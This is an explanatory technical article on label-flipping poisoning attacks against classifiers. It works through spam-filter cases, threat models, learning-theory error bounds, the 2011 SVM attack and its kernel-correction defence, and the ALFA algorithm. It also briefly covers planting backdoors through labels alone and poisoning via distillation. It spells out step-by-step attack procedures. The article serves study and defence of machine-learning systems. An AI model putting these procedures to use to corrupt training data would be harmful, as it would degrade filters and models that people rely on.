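# Label-flipping attacks on classifiers: support vector machines, deep networks and graph networks

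## What a label-flipping attack is

In a label-flipping attack, an adversary changes some of the labels in a machine learning training set but not the examples. The target is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. A training algorithm derives the classifier's rules from examples, each with a label that records its class. If enough of the labels are false, or a few well-chosen ones are, the resulting rules are wrong. Researchers developed such attacks against support vector machines in 2011 and have since extended them to deep networks and to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

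Spammers have used label flipping against Gmail's spam filter. Users can report that a message is not spam, and these reports feed back into the filter's training. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview that draws on Google's own defences, Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge quantities of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The false reports change only a message's label, not its content, but a filter trained on enough of them would let more spam through. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples any one user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. With a cap, the number of false reports spammers can contribute depends on how many accounts they control. He also recommends testing every newly trained filter against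 the old one and on a curated test set before release.

### Who can change labels but not inputs

Spammers control the messages they write as well as the labels they report, but others can change only the labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in *Neurocomputing* in 2015) gives several examples. In collaborative spam filtering, anyone with an account behind the shared filter can misreport the mail that arrives there. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, asked users to confirm or correct its verdicts, then used the answers to update its classifier. The last example is "crowdturfing" sites, which connect paying customers with workers who will run spam campaigns on social networks. Researchers train detectors on data from these sites, so the sites' administrators can pollute the data at its source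 (and could presumably falsify the entries as well as the labels).

Paid annotation gives more people the chance to flip labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than 14 million images, got its labels from anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) point out in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that honest workers already make many mistakes, which helps a colluding group hide deliberate ones. They also discuss knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the predictions of a larger "teacher" model instead of on human labels. Even if the developer's images are clean, whoever supplied the teacher controls every label. The supplier also has finer control than a crowd worker, because a teacher can output probabilities, such as 70 per cent deer and 30 per cent truck, while a worker has to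 name one class.

### How it differs from other attacks

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data a model trains on. Poisoning happens before or during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises an input to get it past an already trained model.

In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort poisoning attacks by whether the adversary alters the labels, the inputs, or both. A clean-label attack perturbs inputs slightly and leaves every label looking correct. An adversary may also inject new examples. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this in 2008 to SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, and made it useless by controlling only 1 per cent of the training messages. Their attack is nearly the reverse of the one on Gmail. The adversary sends mail stuffed with words from legitimate correspondence. The victim correctly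 labels it as spam, and the filter then starts to treat those ordinary words as signs of spam, even though every label in the training set may be correct.

Label flips are in one respect easier to spot than clean-label poison, because anyone who compares a flipped example with its label can see the mistake. But they add no strange-looking artefacts to the data, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), so an automatic check that looks only at the inputs cannot detect them.

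Attacks also differ in their goal. An indiscriminate attack aims to make the classifier useless by raising its error rate on all inputs. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs or one chosen class, such as mail from a single sender, preferably without affecting other inputs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. Attackers usually plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and giving those images a false label. Jha and colleagues showed that changing labels alone can be enough, although for years most researchers had thought that the attacker must also control the images.

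The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists six capabilities an attacker may have. One entry, "label limit", covers attackers who cannot change the labels. The list has no separate entry for attackers who can change only the labels, such as crowd workers and users with a report button.

### What the attacker knows and can afford

Most of the research assumes a very well-informed attacker. Xiao and colleagues assume perfect knowledge, meaning that the attacker has the whole training set and knows which algorithm the victim will run on it. NIST calls this a white-box attack and justifies studying it as a test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was built and can at most query it. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the type of model but not the data, or have other data of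 the same kind.

The attacker may, however, flip at most $L$ labels, a budget fixed in advance. Papers often give the budget as a share of the training set, so 10 per cent of 500 examples means 50 flips. Xiao and colleagues also count every flip equally against the budget, whichever example it falls on, and they name this as a limitation of their work. A moderator is more likely to notice an obvious advertisement for pills marked as legitimate than a misfiled borderline newsletter, so a realistic budget would count the first flip more heavily.

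### Support vector machines

The early attacks target the support vector machine, or SVM, and its mathematics helps explain which labels are worth flipping. If the training examples are points in two colours on a sheet of paper, many straight lines may separate the colours. An SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side of it. If no line separates the colours cleanly, the SVM allows some points to lie inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line, but penalises each one.

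In symbols, there are $n$ training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a list of numbers, with labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The decision function is

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b$$

and the SVM predicts $+1$ when $f(x)$ is zero or more and $-1$ otherwise. The boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$. The strip between $f(x) = -1$ and $f(x) = +1$ is the margin, and its width is $2/\lVert w \rVert$, so a wide margin means a small $w$. Training consists of choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

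$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards a wide margin. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss, which penalizes violations of the margin. The product $y_i f(x_i)$ is positive when the prediction agrees with the label. Once it reaches 1, the point is on the correct side and not inside the margin, so the loss is zero. As the product falls below 1, the loss grows linearly without limit. The constant $C$ sets how much violations matter relative to the width of the margin. With a large $C$, the SVM follows the labels closely, including any false ones.

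A point with label $+1$ and $f(x) = 3$ has zero loss. Flipping the label changes the product of the label and $f(x)$ to $-3$, which raises the loss to 4. The increase would be larger if the point were further from the boundary. The training algorithm can reduce this added loss only by moving the boundary away from its correct position or by shrinking $w$.

Straight boundaries are often too crude, and SVMs get curved ones from a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The most common choice, the RBF kernel, gives a similarity of 1 to identical inputs and lets it fall towards zero as they move apart. With a kernel the decision function becomes a weighted vote of the training points:

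$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

Each point votes for its own label, with more force on inputs similar to it, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of its vote. The training algorithm finds the weights by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, y_i y_j\, k(x_i, x_j) - \sum_i \alpha_i \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

This is the dual of the problem above and has the same solution. The labels appear in the double sum as products $y_i y_j$, so flipping one label reverses the sign of every term that pairs that point with another.

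The weights sort the training points into three kinds. Points beyond the margin on their proper side have $\alpha_i = 0$, and the SVM would be the same without them. Points exactly on the edge of the margin normally have a weight between 0 and $C$ and help fix the boundary's position. Points that violate the margin have the full weight $C$. Flipping the label of a point that lay safely beyond the margin turns a point with no influence into a severe violator. Unless retraining moves the boundary far enough to accommodate the new label, the point counts toward the wrong class with weight $C$, the largest the SVM allows. This cap also limits the damage, because no single mislabeled point can have a weight above $C$.

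### Graph neural networks and scarce labels

Some data form a network. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper's features are the words it contains. Assigning every paper to a subject is an example of node classification. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, layer by layer. After one layer, a node's representation holds information from its direct neighbours, and after two, it also holds information from their neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the standard example.

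Typically, people label only a few of the nodes by hand, and the GNN has to classify the rest. Here $n$ counts only the labelled nodes, so it can be tiny even when the graph is large, and each label affects the model far more than it would among thousands of independent photographs. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Karate Club network, a small graph of friendships used as a test case since the 1970s. Flipping a single label lowered the accuracy of a GCN by 50 per cent. The paper also cites a result on a reduced version of Cora-ML, a citation graph, where one flip lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 17 per cent.

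A very wide GNN trained on the hinge loss, with a suitable penalty on its last layer, behaves like an SVM whose kernel comes from the network's structure. Sabanayagam and colleagues use this to apply the dual form above to GNNs and to prove how many labels can be flipped without changing a prediction.

### The attack as a bilevel problem

An attacker who wants the best $L$ flips faces an optimisation problem with another optimisation inside it. Write $y$ for the true labels, $z$ for the tainted ones, and $f_z$ for the classifier that results from training on $z$. The attacker's problem is then

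$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{z \in \{-1,+1\}^n} \quad & \text{error of } f_z \text{ on correctly labelled data} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & f_z = \text{the result of training on } (x_1, z_1), \dots, (x_n, z_n), \\
& \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[z_i \neq y_i] \le L.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the attacker's objective. The attacker chooses the labels $z$ but cannot change the inputs $x_i$. The middle line describes the victim, who assumes the tainted labels are correct and trains on them as well as possible. This inner optimisation makes the problem bilevel. The last line is the attacker's budget. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the labels that differ from the true ones.

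The attacker cannot compute the top line directly, because it depends on the error on all future inputs, which the attacker does not know. Xiao and colleagues replace that error with the SVM's training objective, with $f_z$ trained on the tainted labels and the hinge loss measured against the true ones. The attacker therefore looks for labels that make the SVM fit the original training data as badly as possible.

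Other attacks keep the two constraints but change the objective. For a targeted attack, the objective is the error on the chosen inputs. For a backdoor, Jha and colleagues maximise the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class, plus a constant times the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The accuracy term is meant to keep the backdoor from being noticed. With more than two classes, the attacker chooses which examples to relabel and which class to give each one.

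Finding the best $z$ is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. With 100 training points and a budget of 10, there are about 19 trillion admissible choices of $z$, and checking them all would require training a new classifier for each. Most attacks in the literature are methods for finding a good $z$, not necessarily the best one.

### Random mistakes and chosen ones

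Labels are often wrong even without an attacker, and classifiers mostly cope. Learning theory addresses how much worse the errors are when an attacker chooses them. For several models of noise, it gives lower bounds on the error that any learning algorithm can guarantee when a share $\eta$ of the training data is bad. For the label flips discussed here, $\eta$ is $L/n$, and "error" means disagreement with the true labels.

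Xiao and colleagues summarise these answers as two lower bounds on the test error. They give $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for stochastic label noise, based on work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, and $2\eta$ for adversarial label noise, based on work by Nader Bshouty and others. The second bound is right, with a qualification given below, but the first applies to a different kind of noise from the one they name.

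In random label noise, each label flips independently with probability $\eta$. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard result that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under such noise, with no error floor of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, as long as $\eta$ is bounded below one half. For every input, the true label remains more likely than the flipped one, so enough data will reveal it.

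That floor comes from a different model, in which an adversary gains control of each example with probability $\eta$ and may then replace both its input and its label. Kearns and Li studied this model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). They proved that an algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ only if $\eta < \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$. For 90 per cent accuracy, the adversary must control fewer than about one example in eleven. Kearns and Li call this a sharp contrast with random label noise. Their paper does give the same expression for random label noise, but only for algorithms that learn from examples of a single class, whereas an SVM is trained on both.

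In their proof, the adversary's examples cancel out the clean ones. In a simplified version, two candidate rules agree everywhere except on one input $x^*$, which appears with probability $\varepsilon$. Clean copies of $x^*$, with the true label, make up a share $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ of the data. The adversary uses its whole share $\eta$ for copies of $x^*$ with the opposite label. When $\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon$, the two labels are equally common, the data look the same whichever rule is true, and the learner can only guess. A wrong guess gives an error rate of $\varepsilon = \eta/(1-\eta)$. This attack requires the adversary to add copies of $x^*$. An adversary who could only flip labels, on examples picked by chance, would reach only a share $\eta$ of the copies, and the true label would still be the more common one.

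Unlike this adversary, a label-flipping attacker can look through the finished data set and choose which labels to flip. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, gave the adversary this power, also let it replace inputs, and proved that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below $2\eta$. The same bound holds when the adversary can change only labels, a model called nasty classification noise. The argument, as Blanc (2026) presents it in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, again uses two rules that differ on a single input $x^*$, which now has probability $2\eta$. The adversary flips the labels on half of the copies of $x^*$. This uses exactly the budget $\eta$ and leaves the labels of $x^*$ evenly split, which exposes the learner to an error of $2\eta$.

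The qualification concerns randomised classifiers. A deterministic classifier always gives $x^*$ the same label, so it may incur the full loss there. If a randomised classifier instead picks between the two labels with equal probability, it is wrong half the time, which halves the loss in this example. Blanc proved in 2026 how much randomisation helps in general.

| Kind of noise | Who picks the bad examples | What may change | Lowest error, deterministic classifier | Lowest error, randomised classifier |
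|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | chance | label | approaches 0 for $\eta < 1/2$ | approaches 0 for $\eta < 1/2$ |
| Malicious | chance | input and label | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ |
| Nasty | adversary | input and label | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac{3}{2}\eta$, or $\eta$ if the learner knows how inputs are distributed |
| Nasty classification noise | adversary | label | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ |

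With a tenth of the labels flipped, the minimum error for an ordinary classifier is 20 per cent if an adversary chose the flips and close to zero if they were random. These figures are for the best possible learner on the hardest possible problem. On a real data set, an attacker may cause less error than $2\eta$, but may also cause more, because an SVM is not the best possible learner under this kind of noise.

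The worst possible problem is also unusual, because it needs an input like $x^*$ that recurs many times in the data. Blanc shows that only such heavy inputs keep deterministic classifiers from doing as well as randomised ones. In a collection of photographs, where hardly any image occurs twice, a suitable learning algorithm could lower the floor from $2\eta$ to about $\eta$.

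## The first attack on support vector machines, 2011

Until 2011, most research on wrong labels treated them as accidents. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied how much an adversary could harm an SVM by choosing which labels to flip. They called the work a preliminary investigation. It presents an attack that picks damaging flips with a simple scoring rule and a defence that changes one matrix in the SVM's training problem. Researchers were still comparing their own defences with that one in 2025.

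### How the attack chooses its flips

The paper's toy example has 100 training points and a budget of 10 flips, which already allows far too many combinations to try them all. Biggio and colleagues generate a limited number of promising sets, train an SVM on each, and keep the set that does the most damage. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data. This gives a weight $\alpha_i$ for every training point and a decision function $f$.
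2. Compute $s_i = y_i f(x_i)$ for every point and divide all the values by the largest. A point deep inside its own class gets an $s$ near 1, a point near the boundary gets one near 0, and a misclassified point gets a negative one.
3. Make up a random SVM by drawing $n+1$ random numbers, one weight for each training point and one for the offset $b$. Call its decision function $f_{\text{rnd}}$.
4. Compute $q_i = y_i f_{\text{rnd}}(x_i)$ and again divide by the largest value. A positive $q$ means that the random boundary happens to put the point in its true class.
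5. Combine these into a single score, $v_i = \alpha_i / C - \beta_1 s_i - \beta_2 q_i$.
6. Sort the points by $v$ and flip the labels of the $L$ lowest.
7. Train an SVM on the tainted labels $z$ and measure its error against the true labels.
8. Go back to step 3 with a new random SVM. After $R$ rounds, keep the $z$ that gave the highest error.

Biggio and colleagues suggest setting both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.1. Some invented values show what the score then does:

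| Point | $\alpha/C$ | $s$ | $q$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep in its class, random boundary agrees | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.17 |
| Deep in its class, random boundary disagrees | 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.01 |
| On the edge of the margin, random boundary agrees | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Misclassified, random boundary agrees | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The first term can add up to 1 to the score, while the other two usually change it by about 0.1 each. So the attacker flips the labels of points with zero weight, which lie beyond the margin on the correct side, before those of most other points. Among these zero-weight points, the order depends on $s$ and $q$.

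The paper's explanation and its algorithm differ slightly here. The text describes flipping labels with unequal probabilities, higher for confidently classified points and lower for those on or inside the margin. But the algorithm sorts the labels and takes the top $L$, which are always the same once the random SVM is fixed. The $R$ candidate sets therefore differ only because of step 3, and with $\beta_2 = 0$ they would all be identical. However many rounds the attacker runs, a set that mixes confident points with a few from near the boundary will hardly ever come up, unless the budget is large enough to exhaust the confident ones.

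The method takes little computation because it trains only $R+1$ SVMs, but it is a heuristic, with no guarantee that the candidates include the best set of flips or one nearly as effective. The attacker must also know the entire training set with its true labels, the kernel and the value of $C$. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with this knowledge could do, and it may well overstate what a less informed attacker could do.

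### Why confident points, and why in both classes

Flipping the label of a confidently classified point can raise its weight from zero to the maximum, $C$, and the retrained boundary then tends to move towards it. Flipping points near the boundary does less damage, because many of them already have weight and their hinge loss rises little when the label changes. Flipping a misclassified point can even help the victim, because its new label matches the side of the boundary it is on.

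A later experiment supports this choice. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues used several strategies to flip up to 30 per cent of the labels in six data sets. On all six, flipping the points farthest from the boundary did more damage to an ordinary SVM than flipping the nearest ones. On Ijcnn1, a standard benchmark, the error averaged over all flip rates was 34 per cent for the farthest points and 14 per cent for the nearest. On four of the six, flipping the nearest points did less damage than flipping points at random. But flips of the farthest points are the easiest for a moderator to spot.

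The attacker uses the random SVM to coordinate the flips. Suppose that the negative points lie on the left of a sheet of paper and the positive ones on the right, with a vertical boundary between them. If the attacker flips only positive points, the boundary shifts to the right. If the attacker flips confidently classified points scattered evenly over both classes, their effects on the boundary largely cancel. Now suppose that the random boundary is horizontal, with its positive side at the top. Then $q$ is high for positive points at the top right and negative points at the bottom left, so the attacker flips those labels. The top half of the sheet now contains mostly negative labels and the bottom half mostly positive ones, so the retrained boundary rotates towards the horizontal. If it rotated by 90 degrees, it would misclassify about half of each class.

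The attack tries $R$ random boundaries because nobody knows in advance which rotation will do the most damage. These boundaries may be less random than they seem, because $f_{\text{rnd}}$ still uses each training point's true label and randomizes only its weight. If the weights are all positive, as in a real SVM, then with many training points the weighted sum gives a boundary that roughly separates the true classes. Most points would then have a positive $q$, and the flips would be less coordinated than intended.

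It is also unclear how much coordinating the flips adds, since most of the damage seems to come from picking points far from the boundary. Xiao and colleagues revised the attack in 2015 to keep the set of flips that tilts the boundary most, rather than the set that causes the most error. In the tests by Weerasinghe and colleagues, the revised attack beat flipping the points farthest from the boundary on four of six data sets, by at most about 6 percentage points, and lost on the other two.

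### Correcting the kernel

An SVM may rely on a few training points with large weights, and false labels on those points distort the whole boundary. To defend against this, Biggio and colleagues spread the influence over more points by building the possibility of label flips into the training problem.

Assume that each recorded label is wrong with probability $\mu$, independently of the others. In the dual problem, the labels of two different points $i$ and $j$ appear in the double sum as the product $z_i z_j$. This product is right if neither label is flipped or if both are, because two sign changes cancel. It has the wrong sign if exactly one is flipped, which happens with probability $2\mu(1-\mu)$. Its expected value is therefore the true product multiplied by

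$$\bigl(1 - 2\mu(1-\mu)\bigr) - 2\mu(1-\mu) = 1 - 4\mu(1-\mu).$$

When a point is paired with itself, the product of the labels is 1 whether or not the label is flipped, so these terms do not change. The correction puts the expected values into the training problem. The defender multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix by $1 - 4\mu(1-\mu)$ and then trains as usual. Later papers call the result the label-noise-robust SVM, or LN-SVM.

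With $\mu = 0.1$ the factor is 0.64, so the terms that pair different points shrink by about a third. At $\mu = 0.3$ the factor is 0.16. At $\mu = 0.5$, where a recorded label carries no information, the factor is 0 and these terms vanish.

The link between shrinking these terms and spreading influence is easier to see after a rearrangement. Write $\rho$ for $4\mu(1-\mu)$. The corrected objective is then

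$$\frac{1-\rho}{2} \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, z_i z_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \alpha_i^2\, k(x_i, x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The first and last terms are those of the ordinary SVM, apart from the factor. The middle term is new and penalizes squared weights. With the RBF kernel, $k(x_i, x_i)$ is always 1, so the penalty is $\rho/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. If one point has a weight of 10, that sum is 100, but if ten points share the same total weight equally, it is only 10. The SVM therefore gives some weight to points it would otherwise have ignored, and relies less on any single one. In the extreme case, when $\mu = 0.5$ and the two classes have equal numbers of recorded labels, every training point gets the same weight. The classifier then takes a vote of the whole training set, in which points more similar to the one being classified count for more.

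The modified matrix is still a valid kernel matrix, so ordinary SVM software can solve the problem. But the derivation has two gaps. The correction does not account for the labels in the constraint $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i = 0$. More seriously, the derivation assumes that labels flip independently with equal probability, which describes careless annotators. The attack in the same paper instead chooses its flips by how confidently the SVM classifies each point, and coordinates them across the classes. The correction can still help against such flips, because spreading the influence across points limits the damage from any few of them, but $\mu$ no longer has its original meaning.

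The defender also has to choose $\mu$. The usual method is cross-validation, which holds back part of the training data, trains on the rest with several settings, and keeps the setting that makes the fewest mistakes on the part held back. But that part also contains flipped labels, so a classifier that has learnt the attacker's labels may score better on it than one that has ignored them. Cross-validation therefore cannot reliably find the right $\mu$, and the defender must know or guess how many labels are false. The same problem affects the choice of $C$.

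### Seven data sets

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack and the defence on seven data sets. They used 60 per cent of each for training and 40 per cent for testing, repeated every experiment five times, and varied $C$ from 0.1 to 100. The flips chosen by their algorithm did more damage than the same number of random ones. Because the attack is a heuristic, the gap between optimally chosen and random flips is probably larger.

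The correction helped mainly when $C$ was high, and sometimes it made the classifier worse. This may be because an ordinary SVM with a high $C$ can put very large weights on a few points, including mislabelled ones, and the correction's penalty on squared weights reduces them. With a low $C$, no point can have much weight and many points reach the cap, so their influence is already fairly even and the correction changes little. Lowering $C$ also limits large weights, so a defender might get part of the benefit that way.

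The penalty also does harm by evening out the weights. Some problems need large weights on a few points because the boundary has fine detail there, and more even weights blur that detail. If the data turn out to be clean, the defender gets this harm without any benefit.

### How the correction fared later

Later researchers treated the correction as a standard defence to beat, and most of them beat it. In 2012 Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, that it withstood random flips but still did badly against their stronger attack, ALFA. Biggio himself co-wrote a critical assessment in 2017, *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, with Demontis and colleagues. They call the correction a heuristic and note that it needs a reliable estimate of the share of flipped labels. Their replacement, the infinity-norm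 SVM, serves the same aim more directly by penalising the largest weight of any training point.

Demontis and colleagues compare the methods on a small artificial problem with 60 training points, of which the revised tilting attack flips 18. The test error rises from 3 to 60 per cent for the ordinary SVM, from 5 to 48 for the corrected SVM, and from 3 to 15 for the infinity-norm SVM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the correction, because they set $\mu(1-\mu)$ to 0.1, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 11 per cent, when the real rate was 30. This shrank the off-diagonal terms to 0.6 of their size, whereas using the real rate would have shrunk them to 0.16. They also used $C = 1$ for the ordinary and corrected SVMs but 0.01 for the infinity-norm SVM. The results are limited evidence in any case, since they come from one small example with only 40 test points.

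Weerasinghe and colleagues ran the broadest test, with five ways of choosing flips on six data sets. They fixed $\mu$ at 0.15 and averaged the errors over flip rates from 0 to 30 per cent. The corrected SVM had a higher average error than the ordinary one in 24 of the 30 combinations. It did worse under random flips on every data set, although its derivation assumes random flips. Some of this is due to the fixed $\mu$, which is too high for clean data and too low for the heaviest attacks.

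Their results also do not fit the 2011 pattern, in which the correction helped mainly at high $C$. On the three data sets where they used $C = 1{,}024$, the correction lowered the error in only two of the fifteen combinations. On one of these data sets, Seismic, it more than doubled the average error, from 21 to 46 per cent, when the attacker flipped the nearest points. Three of the correction's six successes came on simulated radio traffic, where $C$ was only 0.40. The correction probably did badly at $C = 1{,}024$ because cross-validation had picked that value for problems that needed large weights, which the correction then suppressed.

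Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested the correction with $\mu$ set to the actual share of flipped labels, which the correction needs but a real defender would rarely know. The results were still mixed. On "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the correction usually did a little worse than the ordinary SVM at $C = 10$ and slightly better at $C = 100$, in line with the original finding. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, it helped when 5 or 10 per cent of the labels were false but hurt when 25 per cent were.

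| Test | Data | $C$ | Labels flipped | Error, ordinary SVM | Error, corrected SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | small artificial set | 1 | 30%, tilting attack | 60% | 48% |
| Weerasinghe and colleagues | Seismic | 1,024 | 0–30%, random | 25.5% | 37.0% |
| Weerasinghe and colleagues | simulated radio traffic | 0.40 | 0–30%, tilting attack | 42.8% | 33.4% |
| Bal and colleagues | two moons | 10 | 10%, far from the boundary | 10.0% | 13.2% |
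| Bal and colleagues | two moons | 100 | 10%, far from the boundary | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Bal and colleagues | digits 1 and 7 | 5 | 10%, influential points | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Bal and colleagues | digits 1 and 7 | 5 | 25%, influential points | 25.9% | 28.8% |

Bal and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee in practice that labels flip independently and with equal probability. Their results support this objection, since the correction was unreliable against flips chosen by an attacker even when it used the correct flip rate. The random-flip results of Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that evening out the weights can also reduce accuracy more than the false labels do, a problem that better knowledge of the attacker would not fix.

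## ALFA, which anticipates how the classifier will be retrained, 2012

The 2011 attack ranks training points by how the SVM classifies them before any label changes, and it retrains only to compare finished sets of flips. But one false label can move the boundary, which may change the order in which the other labels are worth flipping. At a conference in August 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert presented ALFA (Adversarial Label Flips Attack), which retrains the SVM during the search so that each choice of flips accounts for how the previous choice would change the classifier. The attacker needs the same inside knowledge as in the 2011 attack. Researchers were still testing defences against ALFA in 2025.

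### Turning two problems into one

In the bilevel problem, the attacker tries to maximise the trained classifier's loss, while the victim trains it to minimise loss, so the two optimisations cannot be merged directly. To merge them, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give the attacker a different goal that is also a minimisation.

Write $J(f, z)$ for the SVM's training objective when a classifier $f$ is measured against labels $z$:

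$$J(f, z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - z_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

As before, $f_z$ is the SVM that results from training on the tainted labels, and $f_y$ is the one trained on the true labels. ALFA looks for the labels that solve

$$\min_{z} \; J(f_z, z) - J(f_y, z) \qquad \text{with at most } L \text{ flips.}$$

The difference is low when the retrained SVM fits the tainted labels well and the original SVM fits them badly. It is zero when no labels are flipped, and it can never be positive because $f_z$ is by definition the classifier with the lowest $J$ on the labels $z$. Its absolute value is the amount by which the victim lowers $J$ by retraining, and ALFA picks the labels that make this reduction largest.

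The inner problem now disappears. Since training means minimising $J(f, z)$ over $f$, the attacker can search over labels and classifiers at the same time:

$$\min_{z,\, f} \; J(f, z) - J(f_y, z).$$

The original SVM $f_y$ does not change during the search, so the attacker trains it only once.

However, this objective does not measure the damage the attack does. The hinge losses are lowest when the retrained SVM fits every label in the tainted training set, and so misclassifies the $L$ flipped points but classifies every other training point correctly. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert argue that a low loss on the tainted labels goes with a high loss on the true ones, and so with a high loss on test data, but the objective does not reward errors on any points other than the flipped ones.

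The flips also cause errors indirectly. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ penalises a contorted boundary, so it favours groups of flips that a single smooth boundary can fit. A smooth boundary that puts a whole group on the wrong side will usually misclassify nearby unflipped inputs too.

### The doubled data set

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert express the choice of labels as numbers that an optimiser can handle. They put every training point into the data twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite one. Each copy gets an indicator, which is 1 if the copy belongs to the tainted training set and 0 otherwise. The two indicators for each point must add up to 1, because a point has only one label.

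That constraint makes half of the indicators redundant. In their 2015 restatement, Xiao and colleagues use a single $q_i$ per point, with $q_i = 1$ if the attacker flips the label and $q_i = 0$ if not. (It has nothing to do with the $q_i$ that the 2011 attack computes from a random SVM.) Each point then has four possible losses:

| | True label kept | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Original SVM $f_y$ | $\xi_i^0 = \max(0,\, 1 - y_i f_y(x_i))$ | $\xi_i^1 = \max(0,\, 1 + y_i f_y(x_i))$ |
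| Retrained SVM $f$ | $\epsilon_i^0 = \max(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i))$ | $\epsilon_i^1 = \max(0,\, 1 + y_i f(x_i))$ |

Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

$$\min_{q,\, w,\, b} \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl[ \epsilon_i^0 - q_i \bigl( (\xi_i^1 - \xi_i^0) - (\epsilon_i^1 - \epsilon_i^0) \bigr) \Bigr] \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \le L.$$

The expression multiplied by $q_i$ is the loss a flip adds under the original SVM minus the loss it adds under the retrained one.

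The 2012 paper also allows each flip to have a different cost, but all its experiments set every cost to 1, so the budget in them is the maximum number of labels the attacker can flip.

### Alternating between flips and retraining

Choosing the best yes-or-no values for the $q_i$ is still NP-hard, so ALFA lets each one take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 means the SVM trains on both copies of the point, giving 70 per cent of the usual weight to the true label and 30 per cent to the false one.

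The procedure then alternates between solving a linear programme and a quadratic programme, both of which standard software can solve exactly. A linear programme has a linear objective and linear constraints. A quadratic programme also has squared terms in its objective, and training an ordinary SVM is one example.

1. Train $f_y$ on the clean data and compute $\xi_i^0$ and $\xi_i^1$ for every point. Set all the $\epsilon_i^0$ and $\epsilon_i^1$ to zero.
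2. Keep the losses fixed and find the $q_i$ that minimise the objective within the budget. This is the linear programme.
3. Keep the $q_i$ fixed and retrain the SVM on the doubled data, with weight $(1 - q_i)C$ on the true copy of each point and $q_i C$ on the flipped copy. This is the quadratic programme, and it gives new values for $\epsilon_i^0$ and $\epsilon_i^1$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solution settles.
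5. Sort the points by $q_i$ and flip the labels of the $L$ highest.

The 2012 pseudocode has a slip in step 5. Its loop keeps flipping labels while the running total of the $q_i$ stays within the budget. But the linear programme has already kept the total over all points within the budget, so the loop would flip every label in the training set. The 2015 version instead flips exactly $L$ labels.

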